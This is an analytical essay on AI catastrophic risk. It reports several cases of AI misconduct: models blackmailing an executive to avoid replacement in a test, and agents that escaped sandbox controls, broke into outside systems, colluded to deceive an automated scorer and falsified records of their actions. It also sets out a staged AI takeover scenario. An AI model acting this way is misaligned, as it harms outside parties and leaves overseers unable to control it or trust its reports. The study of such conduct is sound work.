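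*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study published by Anthropic, tested 16 leading models by giving them control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the researchers gave the model a harmless business goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. The model then learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of trials. Models from several other developers also did so in most trials.

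The scenario was artificial. The researchers put the compromising information in plain view and made the alternatives to blackmail unlikely to work, so the 96% rate doesn't show how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. A model might also treat such a neat plot as fiction and write the obvious next scene.

Lynch and colleagues checked whether the models were just acting out a story by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This weakens the explanation that the model was just acting out a story. It also makes testing less reliable, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. However, the researchers did not assign the model's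 conclusion at random, so whatever led it to call a trial real could also have made blackmail more likely.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, something similar happened outside a fictional setting. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer over a long period) must break into a particular program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in these tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

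OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on site for six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already available to the public.

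The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had quickly worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check whether they had found it by permitted means. Hundreds of them then worked together on ways to deceive the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by handing in the answers they already had.

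Many of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 (22%), and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible exercise could give up or look for a way to cheat, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up.

Two other findings are more troubling than the cheating. Agents sometimes risked ruining their own exercise to get information for the group, and some experimented with falsifying the records of what they had done. METR found clear evidence of such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it detected were small trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people, although people would read the same records.

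OpenAI quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and refused to join. Others hesitated and then continued, including one that dropped its objections when another agent told it to go ahead. Of the 533 agents that had been using the main message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined.

METR's account also has limits. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it misled them about conduct involving copies of itself. They could not run OpenAI's internal model. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but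 used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis.

### Explanations other than a desire for power

An essay from the University of Sydney argues that the models "simply optimised" for the test they had been given, and that the real failure was OpenAI's security. It warns that these systems' fluent language leads people to imagine a mind awakening. The evidence supports much of this. The agents were trying to get a good score, and nothing in either report suggests that they wanted to rule anyone.

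However, saying that the agents were simply seeking a score leaves out too much. In late July, before the detailed reports appeared, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not even have considered their work to be cheating. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts support the employee's view better than Fortune's suggestion. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised, and many carried on regardless. Seeking a score in a way that the developers did not intend is also a form of misalignment, so score-seeking is not an alternative explanation to misalignment.

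Training may explain why the agents cooperated so readily. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* mentions reports that the model had been tuned to cooperate, which would make the messages less surprising. OpenAI similarly says that it trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. Such a spread would not be mysterious, but it would be an ordinary example of the problem that worries MIRI, in which developers reward one kind of behaviour and get another along with it.

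OpenAI also ran the tests without many of the safeguards it applies to its products. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during these exercises, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This comparison suggests that the July conduct is a poor guide to what customers will encounter.

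If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10 of those 1,000 agents. Ten agents would find it much harder to assemble a large group, but one capable agent might be enough for a serious break-in. The hundredfold figure also comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

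Poor supervision made things worse. In PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, an expert called OpenAI's monitoring very weak. OpenAI concedes that an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, more than a month before the attack, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

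These failures can be fixed, which is somewhat reassuring. But the company had a warning and did not act on it in time, which bears on Carlsmith's expectation that smaller accidents would give people a chance to respond. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. That seems right, since better security would have contained the agents without changing what they were trying to do.

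### How far the evidence reaches

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she gives her personal view that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Earlier cases typically involved a single agent that altered a test or opened a file of answers. In the July incident, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted any one of them.

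In Cotra's takeover scenario, AI agents first set up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers and weaken the systems that might detect it. They then recruit newer and more capable models as the company builds them. The company hands more and more of its work to these models, until the hidden group controls the development of its successors. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems. At the end of August 2026, Cotra thought that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

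That first step forecasts a capability by a specific date, which is the sort of claim Andreessen said was missing. The later steps have much less evidence behind them. The July agents did not try to stay hidden from people for long, and they often got in one another's way. Their shared goal was to pass an exercise. Taking over a company would require agents to keep a common purpose for months or years after their individual tasks had ended, and to hide it from people who were looking for it. Cotra acknowledges that the agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky". She thinks they easily could have, but neither she nor anyone else has observed that.

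A commenter on her article suggested a simpler reading, in which the system tries very hard to complete its task and communicates and conceals things because doing so helps. This describes the July incident well and is close to instrumental convergence. OpenAI noticed that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group later. So the incident is evidence that agents sometimes acquire more power over computers than their task calls for. Thorstad's objection still holds, because wanting more access in order to pass a test is very different from pursuing power until humanity has permanently lost its own.

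Nate Soares of MIRI called the incident "GPT's first felony" in an interview published by DT Next. The phrase conveys how a court might treat a person who did the same thing, but a first felony is little evidence of whether the offender will overthrow the state. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy research group, is more restrained. It places three incidents from the summer of 2026, involving models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, at Level 2 of IST's scale for loss of control. Because more than one company had such an incident, a mistake peculiar to OpenAI is a less convincing explanation.

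METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behavior. Those questions matter more for superintelligence than the number of agents does. The evidence shows that capable systems sometimes knowingly exceed their instructions, and can do so together and on a large scale. This makes Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence about disempowerment.

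### Why proof may come too late

Nobody could learn from a takeover that had already succeeded, so researchers have to study weaker systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that it is often hard to tell whether results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

An invented example shows how much it matters whether a system can hide its intentions. Suppose a safe system passes a certain test 99% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that a new system would seize power if it could.

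| | Dangerous system can't hide | Dangerous system can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous system passes | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 1% | 9% |
| Chance of danger after a failure | 91% | 53% |

Passing a single safety test removes most of the worry if dangerous systems reveal themselves when tested, but it is almost no evidence of safety if they can hide. A failure is still alarming in that case. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because a system that can hide once can probably do it again.

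This version of the argument that good behaviour proves little avoids Andreessen's charge because researchers can test whether systems are able to hide misconduct. The evidence so far is mixed. Some of the July agents falsified records of their actions, but METR found that they showed no sign of trying to disguise their written reasoning, and OpenAI says that its monitors were very effective at flagging the misconduct when it applied them afterwards. Passing a test therefore still provides some evidence of safety, but it would provide less if later systems learned to keep incriminating reasoning out of what they write.

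Early evidence could also become harder to obtain. Cotra fears there may not be another warning this clear, because future agents could hide their actions better and companies could conceal the problem. But evidence could instead become easier to obtain, because companies now know what to look for and more capable monitoring systems may expose conduct that people would once have missed.

### The standard of proof for unprecedented risks

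Governments do not usually wait for a disaster before they guard against it. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, although no such asteroid had struck in recorded history.

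Nuclear safety is an example closer to AI, because the hazard came from a new machine. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents that had not yet happened. Its engineers listed the sequences of faults that could lead to a release of radiation, estimated how often each part would fail, and combined the figures. The method allowed regulators to discuss a meltdown without having seen one, but it also produced false confidence. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary after reviewers found that the study had understated the uncertainty in its numbers.

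Much of the data that makes these estimates possible doesn't exist for AI. Astronomers can study craters and orbits, and nuclear engineers have records of how often valves and pumps fail, but nobody has failure rates for the steps by which a superintelligence might take over. We can't settle the matter by precaution alone either, because almost any measure has its own risks. A ban on superintelligence might prevent a catastrophe, but might also delay cures for diseases that kill millions of people.

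More burdensome measures should therefore require stronger evidence. Weak evidence is enough to justify monitoring agents during tests or requiring companies to report serious incidents, because these steps impose little burden and would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. A worldwide halt to development would need much stronger evidence. Someone can consistently think that the July incident justifies monitoring and reporting but falls far short of justifying a halt. Requiring proof of catastrophe before taking any action is harder to defend, because governments don't require such proof before addressing the risks from asteroids or reactors.

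### Pascal's mugging

The remaining complaint is that the case for concern relies on enormous stakes to make up for a negligible probability. Philosophers call an extreme case of this Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007, and Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a short dialogue in 2009.

In a typical version, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save 10^20 lives in return. You think the chance that the stranger will keep this promise is only one in 10^15. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected benefit of 100,000 lives, which is worth far more than a wallet. If you still refuse, the stranger can promise to save more people. A person who always acts on this calculation will hand over everything to anyone who names a large enough number.

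Most people conclude that this reasoning is flawed, though philosophers disagree about why. Some reply that the promise should become less believable as it grows. Others reply that the stranger has given no reason to think handing over the wallet will save lives rather than end them.

The argument about superintelligence differs from the mugging if the probability of catastrophe is anywhere near Carlsmith's estimate. A 5% chance that all eight billion people alive will die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Wearing a seat belt is sensible even though the chance of dying on an ordinary car journey is far smaller, well below one in a million. The argument also describes a mechanism, and evidence from real systems can make parts of it more or less believable.

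A problem like Pascal's mugging can still arise when advocates calculate the value of a single donation. Suppose a donation lowers the probability of extinction by one part in ten billion. On average, it saves 0.8 of a life if we count only people now alive, and a million lives if we count the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's calculation. A donor who finds the donation worthwhile only because of the second figure is relying on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit.

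Even then, the comparison is not exact. A hundred million such donations would lower the probability by a full percentage point if their effects simply added up, as votes do in an election. The stranger's promise would remain unbelievable however many wallets he collected. So whether the charge of mugging is fair depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much a serious collective effort could reduce that likelihood. It is fair against someone who puts the whole risk at one in a trillion and still wants to spend billions, but not against someone who puts it at one in a hundred.

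## Estimating the probability from surveys and forecasts

The case for a large effort is much stronger if the chance of catastrophe is one in ten than if it is one in a thousand. Nobody can measure that chance, so people rely on surveys, forecasts and personal guesses. People in the field call such an estimate "p(doom)". The estimates range from almost zero to near certainty, partly because people disagree and partly because they are estimating different events over different periods.

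### Personal probabilities

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his own view rather than the company's, and that he considered the risk from current models low. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

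Grey and Segerie list older estimates second-hand, including 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, under 0.01% for Yann LeCun and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. They warn that some people mean extinction and others mean permanent disempowerment. Which outcome is meant can change an estimate a lot. For Christiano, they list only the 46% chance he gave in 2023 that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. They leave out his lower estimates of 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most humans dying within those ten years.

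Deadlines also get misreported. The decade in Hubinger's claim ends in 2036, but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) describes the claim as a chance of destruction "by 2030", and the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade". Both versions bring the deadline forward, which makes the claim considerably more alarming.

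### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys on the subject. In October 2023 it questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the results. Each participant who reached the questions on extinction got one of three versions:

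- The broad version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.
- Another version added "within the next 100 years". The median was again 5%, and the mean was 14.4%.
- The remaining version asked about the same outcome, but only if it came from humans' inability to control AI systems. The median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.

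The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. AI Impacts says that between a third and a half of participants gave at least 10%, depending on the question.

The question about control describes a narrower event than the broad one, since AI could also contribute to extinction while people still controlled it, for example in a war. A narrower event can't be more probable, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves. People also tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median straight from 5% to 10%.

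That is a reason for caution about the next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Among the 1,489 people who answered the question about extinction or permanent severe disempowerment, the median probability was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, as Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Researchers may have become more worried since 2023, but the doubled median is weak evidence of that. They also answered a year and a half before the Hugging Face incident.

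### Tournaments and forecasting panels

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 specialists in various risks. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in mixed teams and revised their forecasts. The institute paid them for accuracy on questions whose answers it could check, and for persuasive explanations.

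The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Excluding the few people who answered zero, the middle 90% of extinction estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

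The institute now runs a standing panel that asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. In late spring 2026 it asked about AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. A Bloomberg article republished by Insider.gr treats the panel as the best available attempt to judge whether AI will kill everyone. Its answer is "probably not", but with odds that remain worryingly high.

Tetlock is also involved in a project that uses AI systems to make the forecasts. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, the forecast chance of AI killing roughly a billion people is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The forecast chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5%.

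People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34.1%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the figures cover every cause. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

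### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey from University College London, seems to contradict all this. The team invited 99,516 people with published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk. Only 10.6% named even the most common worry, malicious use.

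Another 4.0% named alignment and control, and 1.0% named disempowerment. An answer could fall into several categories, so the three together cover at most 8.4% of respondents. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

The question was about each person's greatest worry, which depends on much more than probability. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance over the next century, but believes AI-generated misinformation is certain and already harmful, could reasonably name misinformation. That researcher would match the AI Impacts median and still be among the 96.6% who did not name existential risk. Another researcher might put extinction at 1% and still name it as their greatest worry.

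O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology, and that policymakers should work on present concerns rather than speculate about future ones. Their result shows that only a small minority of the field treats extinction as the main problem. It doesn't show that the rest consider extinction improbable, because nobody asked them that. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This doesn't show how probable they think a catastrophe is either, since a person could favour those policies because of a 2% risk or a 50% one.

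### Which figures can be compared

| Source and date of answers | Event | Deadline | Median (mean) | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI specialists 3% | Excludes disempowerment |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI specialists 12% | Humanity could recover |
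| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% (16.2%) | No deadline |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 100 years | 5% (14.4%) | Runs past 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | None | 10% (19.4%) | Names one cause |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | None reported | 10% (18%) | Lower response than in 2023 |
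| AI forecasters, 2026 | AI kills about 10% of humanity | 2050 | Under 5% | Forecasts by machines |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (34.1%) | Covers every cause |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Existential risk named as greatest worry | None | 3.4% of respondents | Not a probability |

Superforecasters and specialists in the tournament answered identical questions, so the eightfold gap between them on extinction is a real difference of opinion. The gap between the tournament's 3% and the summit's 25% is much harder to interpret, because the two figures cover different events and causes and come from different people.

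### Sources of error

Surveys attract people who care about the subject. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% before the discussion began, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. That is three times the researchers' mean. The summit has the same problem, since few people devote their careers to a risk they consider negligible. Selection can also lower an estimate. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. Ignorance may have made them complacent, or they may have found the worry implausible and never read about it.

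Where researchers work may also affect their views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the frontier companies. O'Donovan's sample was 77% academic and research staff, so it is weak evidence about the views of the people building the most capable systems.

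Most people who receive these surveys don't answer them. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a 15% response rate from 18,459 working addresses. Half of those who answered gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance. The share of everyone contacted who would say the same could be anywhere from under 8%, if no nonrespondents would, to over 90%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is believable, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But worried people within each group may still have been more likely to answer.

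AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that the London survey had a worse response rate, at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of invitations, so the criticism is fair.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions were written from a doomer's perspective, and that some asked respondents to assume machines would outperform humans at every task. The three extinction questions did not include that assumption, but respondents answered them in a survey that had just asked them to imagine such machines.

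Examples and number formats can move an answer much further. In a survey of US college graduates connected with the tournament, the median chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was about 2% when people answered in percentages, but about one in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. The graduates weren't specialists, but many of them can't have had a settled probability in mind if these changes lowered the median by a factor of more than half a million.

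Even in a perfect sample, nobody would have a track record of predicting human extinction. Forecasters can prove their skill on elections or wars, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but it is unclear how much of that skill carries over to unusual ones. On one of the tournament's short-range questions, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. An AI system did so in July 2025. This counts somewhat against the sceptics' picture of slow progress, although the institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

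People can also misread a forecast because of how the question was worded. The institute's panel asked experts what share of panellists would later say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this share as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a reader objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

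### Why debate did not close the gap

Superforecasters' and specialists' forecasts barely converged during the tournament, despite months of argument. The institute wondered whether the two groups had misunderstood each other or hadn't tried hard enough, so in 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

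By then, each side could state the other's case well, but they disagreed about which assumption to start from. Sceptics noted that humanity has survived every previous technology and that dramatic predictions usually fail, so they wanted strong evidence before abandoning a very low probability. The worried group started from the idea that a more intelligent species tends to displace a less intelligent one, and wanted strong evidence that AI would be an exception.

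People with such different starting points can agree on what a piece of evidence means and still end up far apart. Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both see a test result that is ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. The first should move to about 1% and the second to about 77%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 76, though neither has made a mistake.

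The institute also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might reduce the disagreement between the groups. The best question it found was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to reduce the disagreement only slightly.

Timing explained some of the remaining disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the worried group. Many sceptics apparently expected powerful AI to arrive slowly, which would put much of the danger after 2100.

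### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they republished in 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should disregard these figures because no sound method supports them. Forecasters have no past AI takeovers to count and no well-tested theory to calculate from, so they have only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor see no way to check whether anyone's judgement on this question is good.

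Forecasts of small probabilities are especially hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none occurs. That would happen 37% of the time if the forecaster was right, and 90% of the time if each disaster had a 0.1% chance. Even a hundred resolved forecasts would be poor evidence of a tenfold error, and forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against repeated outcomes because it can occur only once.

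Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that "forecasters feel it is about 10%" is not one that a reasonable sceptic has to accept. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

Defenders of these estimates reply that declining to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement, since a government that ignores the risk acts as if it were tiny and one that bans superintelligence acts as if it were large. Stating the number at least lets other people argue with it. Every decision does assume something about the risk, but the assumption can be vague. For example, refusing insurance shows only that someone thinks the expected loss is smaller than the premium.

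The resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour can't settle choices such as whether to halt development, where the right answer depends on whether the risk is closer to 0.01% or 10%. To make that choice, a government needs at least a rough range for the probability, which it should be able to defend with arguments about how AI systems behave, rather than with a survey median alone.

### A usable range

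A reasonable working range for the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 is 1% to 10%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is probably too low for the lower bound because it excludes disempowerment, dates from 2022, and comes from people who underestimated how fast AI would improve. The summit's 25% is too high for the upper bound because the respondents had already chosen to work on these dangers and were counting every cause. The AI Impacts medians are between 5% and 10%, though without the 2100 deadline, and Carlsmith's premise-by-premise estimates are in about the same range.

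This range is a judgement based on flawed evidence and has no statistical confidence level. Many informed estimates fall outside it, including LeCun's below and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's above. Anyone who bases a decision on the range should check whether the decision would change if the probability were 0.1% or 25%.

The range also covers futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence. If the overall risk is 5%, all of it comes from superintelligence, and there is a 50% chance that someone builds one by 2100, then the risk if someone does is 10%. A government deciding whether to permit such a system needs that higher figure.

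As one of Hanania's readers pointed out, some forecasters may give low estimates because they expect strict government regulation. Using those estimates to argue that regulation is unnecessary would undermine the assumption that made them low.

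## Calculating how much effort the risk would justify

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American regulators use roughly this sum, called the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

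In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the same figure to extinction, starting with a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. Jones admits that the comparison is loose and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

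The $100,000 would be worth paying only if it removed the whole risk. Jones therefore built a model that accounts for how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### The choice between consumption and safety

In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. After some years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. More spending lowers the probability of extinction, δ(x). V is the value of the rest of a person's life if humanity survives, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The person should keep adding to x until:

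u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction from consuming one more dollar today. The right side is the drop in extinction risk from spending that dollar on safety instead, multiplied by the value of the life it might save. If even the first dollar reduces the risk too little to justify the lost consumption, the best amount to spend is zero.

Jones also needs a curve for how spending lowers the risk:

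δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

The risk starts at δ₀, and spending can remove only the fraction φ of it. Each extra dollar removes less than the one before, at a rate set by α. Jones calculates α from ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. Over a period of T years, α = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
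|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life | 180 years of consumption ($10 million) | 90–270 years |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |
| Annual discount on the future | 1% | Fixed |
| Value of future generations | None | None |

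Jones also assumes that an extra dollar matters less to richer people. If someone's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth a quarter as much to them.

These inputs depend on major assumptions. Jones assumes that someone will build the technology regardless of spending on safety. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that such models also assume that a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans. A single number, δ₀, therefore represents the whole argument about power-seeking and disempowerment.

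### The baseline by hand

A 40-year-old American with 40 years left will have 30 left when the risk arrives in ten years. That reduces the value of their life from $10 million to $7.5 million, and discounting reduces it a little more, to about 120 years of consumption. Half of a 1% risk is removable, so removing that half is worth 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, or 60% of one year's GDP.

Jones then subtracts a term for the effectiveness of spending, 1/(ξT). With ξ = 0.5 and T = 10, this term is 0.2, or 20%. The result is approximately 60% − 20% = 40% of GDP every year for a decade.

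That is far above the exact optimum of 15.8%, because the shortcut works only for small amounts of spending. It treats every dollar as if it were as effective as the first. In fact, if one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, the next removes only half of what remains. Putting the full curve back into the calculation lowers the answer from 40% to about 21%. The shortcut also treats the sacrifice as equally painful throughout, but people who have given up a fifth of their income miss the next dollar more. Allowing for this brings the answer down to 15.8%. The exact condition is:

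e^(6.93x) = 4.23 × (1 − x)²

At x = 0.158, both sides equal about 3.0. In Jones's March 2025 version, this level of spending removes two thirds of the removable risk and lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. When he allowed for risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%. These shares of runs are not probabilities that the country should spend those amounts, because nobody knows whether every value in Jones's ranges is equally likely.

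Jones's claim became more cautious between the January 2025 draft and the published chapter, though the main figures hardly changed. In the draft's abstract, he called it "optimal" to invest at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios. In the chapter's abstract, he writes that such spending "can be justified", and he extends the period over which the risk might arrive from a decade to "the next decade or two". His August 2025 slides repeat the January simulation results.

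### A mismatch of units

The 15.8% figure is too high because the spending would cost more than the risk reduction is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP. Removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP, and this spending removes just two thirds of it.

The trouble appears to be a mismatch of units. In the equation for the optimum, one unit of spending is a decade of output, which is why Jones enters a single year's GDP as one tenth. But he calculates that a life is worth 120 years of consumption and enters it as 120 units. The equation therefore values each life at 120 decades of consumption, or about $100 million, ten times the regulators' figure.

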